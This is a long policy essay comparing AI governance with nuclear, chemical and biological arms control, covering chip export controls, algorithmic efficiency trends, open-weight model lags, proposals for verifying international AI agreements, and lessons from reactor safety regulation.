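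Every country's nuclear weapons depend on highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A bomb design is information that can be copied, and spies carried one out of Los Alamos, but a country with a design still has to make or obtain the material. Both materials are radioactive, which helps inspectors find traces of undeclared work. Nuclear material also gets used up. Each new bomb needs its own batch, and a power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, so suppliers keep some hold over their customers.

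Nuclear inspectors use a unit called the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. The glossary also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts if it had everything else ready.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
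|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that these figures are not the minimum a bomb requires, though people often think they are. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. The IAEA uses 8 kg partly because it is chronically short of money and would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted the lower figure. Still, the range is narrow. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium in 1945, and eighty years of better engineering have not made it possible to build a bomb with a few grams.

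Enriching uranium has become much easier, however. The wartime plants at Oak Ridge used enormous amounts of electricity. Modern centrifuges use about a fiftieth as much electricity as gaseous diffusion and fit inside an ordinary-looking factory. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Nuclear controls have therefore faced improving methods too. They have survived partly because a country with better centrifuges still needs about as much uranium as before.

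### The case for controlling chips

Girish Sastry and colleagues made the best-known case for controlling AI through computing power in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A developer needs data, algorithms and computing power, and only the last is physical. A government can count chips, block their sale and see the large sites that house them.

The supply chain for AI chips is also extremely narrow. According to *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025), Nvidia dominates chip design, a single company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes most of the best chips, and TSMC depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Uranium has no comparable bottleneck, since more than a dozen countries mine it.

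Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) proposes a diplomatic bargain based on this bottleneck. He modelled the plan on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", which offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology. In Hatz's summary, member countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share AI's benefits widely and jointly withhold essential inputs such as chips from non-members.

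AI chips differ from uranium in some large ways that even supporters of chip controls have to concede. Chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors cannot find a small hidden stock. They have many lawful uses, and the chip that trains a frontier model can also forecast the weather or render a film. Most importantly, training does not use up the chips, and anyone who has the resulting weights can copy them. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, which produces the dangerous material, than like uranium. But centrifuges have to enrich more uranium for each new bomb, while further copies of a trained model require no further training.

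Horowitz and Kahn conclude that governments cannot withhold any input to AI the way they withhold plutonium. They call the nuclear regime essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Smugglers already get advanced chips into China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own.

A country could build a bomb with 8 kg of smuggled plutonium, whereas a frontier AI developer needs tens of thousands of chips. Chip controls can therefore miss a lot of smuggling and still hold a rival back. They would fail if the number of chips needed fell quickly, and the number needed to reach any given level of capability does fall quickly.

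### What better algorithms do to a compute limit

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer who needs 10^26 operations to reach a capability now would need about a sixth as many in a year, and 10^26 ÷ 6^t after t years.

| | Operations needed | H100 chips running for 100 days | Plutonium for one bomb |
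|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | about 29,000 | 8 kg |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | about 4,800 | 8 kg |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 800 | 8 kg |

The chip figures assume Nvidia's H100, a 2022 design that can do about 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of its peak. Eight hundred of them fit into a hundred standard servers, which would not stand out in a commercial data centre. A government that wanted to keep the capability from everyone else would have to track stocks of 29,000 chips in the first year. Two years later it would have to track stocks of 800, which are far more common.

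The sixfold rate is uncertain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. At this rate, the capability in the table would still take about 2.8 × 10^25 operations after two years, ten times as many as Ho and colleagues' rate implies.

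But Patel and Han's largest training runs used only 10^19 operations, and many improvements help mainly in bigger runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. The rate near the frontier could therefore be well above twofold. The same effect favours developers who have a lot of compute, because a group with few chips gains less from a new method.

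The table also leaves out growth at the frontier. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, and the highest current estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If efficiency also improves sixfold a year, a developer who keeps up with the growth in compute increases its effective compute about 26-fold a year, while one limited to the same chips increases it sixfold. The second developer can reach last year's capabilities but falls further behind the leader.

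Running a model at scale also takes chips. Training happens once, but serving millions of users or running thousands of AI agents uses compute continuously. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's compute bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Someone who steals a model but has only a few dozen chips can run it, but not as large numbers of agents at once.

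### Smaller training runs than outsiders thought

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities.

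The disclosure is a problem for laws that identify dangerous models by their training compute. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control and set the threshold at 10^26 training operations. The Trump administration cancelled the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. If the rule had survived, it would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

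Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been recommending a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He argued that regulators should also look at what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Lowering the threshold helps only briefly, because if algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, it makes up for a tenfold cut in about 15 months.

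OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A limit on loss would apply to a capable model even if it was trained with little compute. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. Outsiders would also find loss much harder to check than a warehouse full of chips.

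The news also worried people who want an international agreement based on monitoring large computing clusters. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) asked in *backslashN's Shortform* whether unmonitored clusters might already be big enough to be dangerous. Another user replied that the news concerned only "most" of the models, so Anthropic's largest could have used more. That is a fair reading, but a regulator would not want to rely on it.

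Compute still matters. Kaplan himself calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. On this model, a laboratory with the same staff and a tenth of the compute would progress at about 35% of the speed. The exponents are rough guesses, but the logic is sound, and Tadepalli thinks it favours limits on research compute. Chip controls may do more to slow the discovery of new methods than to block any particular training run. But a laboratory short of chips can still use methods discovered elsewhere once they are published.

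### How far behind is everyone else?

Open-weight models give a rough measure of how long a capability stays with the companies that first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a closed model first matched the scores of the best open-weight models. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows until the next open release (Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out), and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

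The lag seems to be longer for hacking, one of the abilities that governments worry about most. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, compares the best open-weight model with earlier closed ones and puts the lag at 6 to 7 months. In July Britain's AI Security Institute measured a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures do not show whether the gap has widened since July.

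Once a model's weights are public, anyone can run it with far fewer chips than it took to train. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at four bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of three standard servers with eight H100s apiece. Twenty-four chips are far too few for any export authority to track. Nuclear technology has no equivalent, because plutonium can't be downloaded.

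Chinese developers have kept close to the frontier with far less hardware than their American rivals. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's total output of compute is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and attributes much of Huawei's difficulty in catching up to export controls. So the controls have clearly restricted China's supply of chips, whatever their effect on its models.

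Having 7% of the compute, a 14-fold shortage, would put a developer about 18 months behind if algorithms improved sixfold a year and nothing else mattered. Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind. Comparing two data centres is a crude way to compare two countries, but part of the reason for the smaller gap is that Chinese companies use American technology in other ways. They rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote use of foreign cloud computing in 2026 at the equivalent of a million H100s, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Chinese companies also buy smuggled chips and train on the outputs of American models (distillation).

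### Export rules for chips and for models

US chip policy has been unsteady. The October 2022 rules restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The January 2025 framework went much further and sorted countries into three tiers: 18 close allies with easy access, embargoed countries with almost none, and everyone else under a cap. Allies in the middle tier objected, and the US government later cancelled the framework without replacing it. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

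The Commerce Department tightened the policy again in November 2026, adding new chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen summit. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how the government and American laboratories acted simultaneously that month against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation. This combined effort is a better test of chip control than the previous four years, when at least one of those routes was usually open. If Chinese models fall well behind during 2027, the sceptics will have underestimated chip control.

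Governments have also begun to control finished models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person, anywhere, use its Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. International access to Fable, the more widely used of the two, returned on 1 July with tighter guardrails.

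This cutoff was faster than any nuclear control, since a supplier who stops selling uranium cannot take back what a customer already has. It was possible because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, and customers could only connect to them remotely. The developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off access this way because users can run their own copies. Export controls on encryption software failed in the 1990s for much the same reason.

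Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China has its own export controls and could restrict its companies' future models. But it did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against one, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Both governments control some AI exports but allow companies to give away models that are only a few months behind the frontier.

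Open models win users and influence abroad, and smaller countries see them as insurance against being cut off. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the June order with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though most of Europe was allied with the United States. Chip controls create the same incentive to build alternatives, and their targets will spend more on doing so the longer the controls work. Huawei has become central to China's AI industry partly because of these controls.

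Chip controls can still delay a rival and influence who reaches a new capability first. They can also limit how many copies of a model a country or criminal group can run, which matters if the danger comes from many copies running at once. They cannot keep a capability scarce for decades, as nuclear controls have done, because the compute it requires keeps falling and a single public release can spread it. Horowitz and Kahn are right that the important decision is how to use the time gained. A six-month lead helps if developers use it to test a new model and fix the software weaknesses it has learned to exploit. If they only train the next model, those weaknesses will remain when everyone else gets the first one.

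## Could inspectors tell permitted AI work from forbidden work?

An inspector can count every chip in a data centre without learning what the chips are being used for. The same chips could be training a model to design medicines or one to break into power companies, and the two jobs would look the same to someone inspecting the racks. An agreement that forbids some AI work and permits the rest needs a way to tell them apart that the data centre's owner will accept.

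### When inspections reveal too little or too much

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two properties of a technology, distinguishability and integration, strongly affect whether governments can agree on inspections. They use "distinguishability" to mean how easily inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones. This depends on what the equipment looks like, whether engineers develop the military and civilian versions separately, where armies and companies put them, and how quickly one can become the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

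If permitted and forbidden uses of a technology look alike, inspectors have to look closely to tell them apart. If the technology is also widely used, a close look is risky for the host because inspectors see much more than they came to check. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn very little about the host's army, but at a drone factory they may learn how a whole range of military and commercial drones work. When a technology's uses are hard to distinguish and it is widely used, any inspection either shows inspectors too little or exposes too much about the host. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

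| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970, early satellites | Warships, military aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since about 1970 |

They sorted 24 weapons technologies in this way, and some changed category over time. In 1964 American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because both countries launched missiles and space rockets from similar pads. By the early 1970s the missiles were in buried silos and the space rockets still stood in the open, so each side could tell them apart in satellite images and agree to limits without inspections. Peaceful and military spacecraft, however, became harder to tell apart. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to wreck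 it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

The pattern is persuasive, but the dead zone contains only five technologies, and Vaynman and Volpe did the sorting themselves. Chemistry could easily have gone in a different category. They count it as having few uses because chemical weapons have a narrow military role, but the civilian chemical industry supplies almost every other industry, and inspectors still gained access to it.

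Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House. They think an inspector would probably have to see a model's algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, which are what companies and armies most want to hide. They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise. For example, a warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so it could pass for a cargo vessel.

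Their remedy is an "AI cartel", in which the leading governments and companies agree to keep military AI visibly separate. Military systems might run on their own hardware and isolated networks, or carry a technical watermark. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of valuable markets. The plan is more realistic than a worldwide treaty, but a government that wanted to cheat would leave the watermark out, and its weapon would then look like a civilian system. The plan also does little about a civilian model that is dangerous in itself.

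### Nuclear safeguards in practice

According to Baker (2023) in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a country without nuclear weapons has to list the sites where it holds nuclear material and keep accounts of what enters and leaves them. IAEA inspectors then visit, typically every one, three or twelve months depending on the material, and compare the accounts with what they find. They count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Between visits, cameras record activity in the stores, and seals show whether anyone has opened the containers.

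Inspectors can't measure everything precisely, so they take random samples. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with a kilogram of plutonium in each, and the government wants to steal 8 kg, the IAEA's figure for one bomb. If it empties eight cans, inspectors who check 50 at random have about a 90% chance of finding at least one empty can. The IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detection with its most sensitive material. If the government takes 40 grams from every can instead, a quick, rough check might miss the loss, but precise measurements of a few cans would reveal it. Inspectors therefore combine quick checks of many cans with precise checks of a few.

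These safeguards work well at the sites that governments declare. According to Baker, no country has tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a safeguarded site. Governments that wanted a bomb built secret sites instead. Iraq hid part of its programme in buildings next to those that inspectors were visiting, and the IAEA found out only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The negotiators who wrote the rules around 1970 had assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret plants and that governments would not accept inspectors roaming their territory.

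The IAEA responded by adopting the Additional Protocol in 1997. A country that signs it must report much more, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuges. Inspectors can also ask to visit almost any location, usually at a day's notice, and wipe surfaces to check for particles of uranium or plutonium. They still rely heavily on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look. Baker found no known case of a government building a secret fuel plant while under the Protocol, though few governments seeking a bomb have been under it.

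The Protocol is voluntary, and governments still make deals without it. The planned nuclear agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia leaves it out, though the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, approved of the inspection terms in November, according to Murphy's *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Iraq also took advantage of inspections being limited to declared sites.

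A government can also refuse to admit inspectors, as Iran did at its enrichment sites after its war with Israel in June 2025. At the time, Iran was thought to have enough highly enriched uranium for as many as ten bombs. A year later Grossi, the head of the UN nuclear agency, was still insisting that inspectors would return under an interim deal with the United States, according to Yamaguchi and Gambrell's *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (2026).

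### Inspecting the chemical industry

The chemical industry is in some ways closer to AI than nuclear power is, because private companies run it and its products go into nearly everything. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and allows the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect commercial plants. Inspectors use three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to decide where to concentrate.

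| Schedule | Example | Peaceful use | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Very little outside research | A country may hold at most one tonne in total |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Companies declare production; inspectors give 48 hours' notice |
| 3 | Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War | Plastics and pesticides | Companies declare large-scale production; inspectors give 120 hours' notice |

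At a plant, inspectors compare the equipment and records with the company's declaration, and they may take samples. Their analyser can run in a "blinded" mode that reports only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so they can rule out nerve agent production without learning what the plant does make. The company can also cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. American chemical companies helped to negotiate these protections and lobbied for the treaty, partly because it restricts trade with countries that stay out.

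OPCW inspectors confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, the last of them in the United States in 2023. They were less successful at finding weapons that governments hid. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes, but international investigators concluded that its forces used sarin in 2017. The treaty lets any member demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory at short notice, but no member did so in its first 25 years.

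The schedules also went out of date. In 2018 attackers poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a Novichok nerve agent, and members added that family of chemicals to Schedule 1 only the following year. But Novichok weapons were already illegal, because the treaty bans making or keeping any toxic chemical for use as a weapon. Inspectors use the schedules only to decide where to look. An AI agreement could likewise ban work based on its purpose and keep a separate list of things to inspect, such as large training runs, which members could update without reopening the treaty.

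### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. It did so largely through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines.

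In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected a leak from the plant but couldn't prove it. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

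Nuclear-style safeguards would have been hard to apply to biological weapons. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a few cells can become a large stock within days, so there is no fixed quantity to account for. Inspections still had some value. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in 1991, knowing from Pasechnik what to look for, and left convinced that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme, despite their hosts' denials.

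Members spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system for the treaty. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying it would not catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. These two objections correspond to the two halves of Vaynman and Volpe's dilemma.

### Who draws the line

The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, argues in the essay *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* (Röhrlich) that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous work. Governments settled it through political, legal and technical bargaining, and they adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable ones. She therefore disagrees with a common objection to the nuclear comparison, that this line is clear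 for nuclear technology but not for AI.

Governments have disagreed about whether uranium enrichment is permitted, and their agreements have treated it differently. Iran has long claimed that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives it a right to enrich, and American governments have often denied this. The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67% uranium-235 and keep a stock of up to 300 kg. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in its 2009 agreement with Washington, but the planned Saudi agreement does not forbid it.

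It is still worth trying to draw a line for AI, even though there is no obvious place for it. The nuclear negotiators could base their limit on a stable quantity, since uranium enriched to 3.67% is as far from bomb material today as it was in 2015. Negotiators could set a similar limit on training compute, but models trained with just under that amount would become more capable every year.

### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

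In May 2023 Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI proposed an international authority for AI projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. Academic proposals add more of the IAEA's functions, such as research and help with peaceful uses. Hatz found that many authors prefer to combine parts of several institutions, including the UN's aviation agency and its climate science panel.

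The IAEA has trouble with enforcement. It can report a country to the Security Council, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no penalties, so other governments have to decide what to do. Any agreement between sovereign states has this problem, and an agency that only reports violations can still be valuable if it does so in time.

A more serious worry is that inspection rules could change too slowly to keep up with AI. The Additional Protocol took six years to write after the discovery in Iraq, and each country then had to ratify it. AI developers would go through many generations of models in that time.

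Inspectors also need something to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how American and Soviet inspectors distinguished permitted missiles from banned ones by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. Any trained expert could check the reading. No comparable instrument can show whether a model is dangerous, and research into models' inner workings has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

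### Baker's case for optimism

Baker, who did much of his research as a contractor for OpenAI, argues that governments could reduce the main difficulties of checking AI to ones that nuclear arms control has already overcome. He limits the claim to very large training runs on specialised chips.

Secrecy is the hardest of these difficulties. But the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, and under the New START treaty, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design. By Baker's rough calculations, inspecting data centres would cost no more than nuclear safeguards, on which the IAEA spent about $150 million in 2022. He also notes that every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA's first safeguards, for example, covered only research reactors.

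His optimism depends on preparation. Engineers would have to develop an affordable way to check chips without exposing the software and data on them, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could extend later.

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that anyone can check AI without exposing its secrets. Whether they are right probably depends on what the agreement limits. The soft cover worked because the treaty limited the number of warheads, so inspectors didn't need to see their design. An agreement that limited the amount of training could work similarly. If the agreement instead limited what a model can do, someone would have to test the model, and the owner would have to trust the tester.

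### What engineers have built so far

The simplest checks need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), seven include on-site inspectors and only four include monitoring features built into the chips.

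To find out what the chips are doing, an inspector could pick jobs at random from the owner's log and run them again. If one job in a thousand were false, rerunning about 2,300 randomly chosen jobs would give a 90% chance of catching at least one false one. But AI chips round their numbers, so an honest rerun might differ slightly from the original, and a cheat could hide extra work in the differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) largely removes this problem for inference (running a finished model) by showing that standard software gives identical results, down to the last bit, if the inspector knows the relevant settings.

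Inspectors could also use cryptographic proofs to check a job. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that cuts the time needed for a proof from minutes to milliseconds. But this method too covers only inference, whereas most proposed agreements would limit training.

Electricity use might reveal undeclared training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip, including recordings in which training was hidden inside declared inference. Hidden training is the right thing to test, but a single chip is much easier to monitor than a hall with tens of thousands. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because the model spends much of its training time generating answers, which looks very much like serving customers.

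Some methods are still only designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes devices that would record a fingerprint of all the data entering or leaving a data centre, but its designers had not yet built a demonstration version. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used a similar approach. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory, and thirty Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one. They never went inside, and checked only outgoing items large enough to be a banned missile. A stolen or secretly trained model would be much harder to spot leaving a building than a missile.

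*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked, where they could run tests without revealing their secrets. The paper rates the prospects as much worse for AI inside weapons and other mobile devices. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising on exported chips first, for example with live video tours in which the auditor directs the camera. This would be a good way to start the limited system that Baker recommends.

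Some proposals would go beyond counting chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict dangerous research as well as large training runs. Research ideas can be written in a notebook, so inspectors would have to watch people. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes human auditors with access to entire laboratories, and notes that most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes. Such auditors would probably catch a lot of forbidden work, but they would also see the secrets that rivals would like to steal.

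According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing AI development. Amodo makes verification hardware and supplied the H200 for the current measurements, so it has an interest in promoting verification.

Nearly all these methods check only declared data centres, and nuclear safeguards failed in Iraq because they checked only declared sites. A secret data centre would also be harder to find than a secret uranium plant, because it leaves no radioactive dust and could be small once algorithms improve. Eight hundred chips draw roughly a megawatt, about as much as a small factory.

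Inspectors would need records of chip sales, tips from intelligence agencies and people willing to talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and four co-authors, includes whistleblowers among its six layers of verification, alongside features built into chips and separate monitoring devices. The West learned more about Biopreparat from Pasechnik than from any instrument, and a secret AI project would also need skilled staff who might leave.

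## Did regulation make nuclear power safe, or too expensive to build?

The owner of a nuclear power station wants to avoid an accident as much as its regulators do, but might have one anyway. AI developers are usually in a similar position, so civil nuclear power is a more natural precedent for safety rules within one country than weapons inspections, which check whether a government is hiding something. Some people conclude from nuclear power that developers should have to show that an AI system is safe before they run it. Others think that rules like this made a clean source of electricity too expensive to compete, and could do the same to AI.

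### How reactor safety works

In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build and run a power reactor. It has to submit a safety analysis showing how the plant would cope with a list of accidents, including a break in the largest cooling pipe, and NRC engineers check the analysis for weaknesses. The company has to prove that the plant is safe, and it risks building one it can't use. The Shoreham reactor on Long Island cost about $6 billion and closed in 1989 without ever selling power commercially, after local officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan.

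Reactor designers assume that any one safeguard can fail, so they use several, an approach called defence in depth. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel encloses the tubes, and a thick containment building encloses the vessel. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a valve stuck open, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radioactivity escaped. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no such building.

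Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely the layers are to fail together. A team led by Norman Rasmussen first applied it to whole power reactors in 1975. With one of its tools, the fault tree, an analyst starts from a bad outcome and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. If two things must both fail, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If either failure would be enough, the analyst adds them, which is nearly exact when both probabilities are small.

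Suppose a plant needs electricity to cool its fuel and has two diesel generators in case the grid fails. The starting figures are invented.

| Event | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The grid fails | Assumed | 0.05 a year |
| One generator fails to start | Assumed | 0.02 |
| Both fail, independently | 0.02 × 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| The plant loses all power | 0.05 × 0.0004 | 0.00002 a year, or once in 50,000 years |

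Now suppose that one generator failure in twenty has a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel. That adds 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 to the chance that both fail, so the plant loses all power about once in 14,000 years. A third generator wouldn't help much if the same fuel stopped it too. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled all but one of the plant's emergency generators.

The NRC's target is no more than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores have melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is a little unfair, since the target applies only to American plants and the three Fukushima meltdowns had one cause. Still, risk assessment has been better at finding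 a plant's weak points than at predicting how often disasters will happen. For example, Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as major dangers four years before Three Mile Island.

Engineers get the failure rates for these calculations from operating plants. Owners regularly test their backup generators, and they must report serious events to the NRC within hours and send a full account within 60 days. But reports help prevent accidents only if they reach the people who need them. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators cut back the cooling, as later happened at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse reactor was at low power, so no harm followed. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that a repeat at full power could be far worse, but his warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

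One work that Hatz reviews recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. The White House did not do this when it announced the US-China incident channel.

### Self-policing and shared insurance

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of Three Mile Island. It sends teams of engineers, some of them from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO shares the grades with the industry's chief executives but not with the public, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years, and its judgment of the management helped force out the company's top executives.

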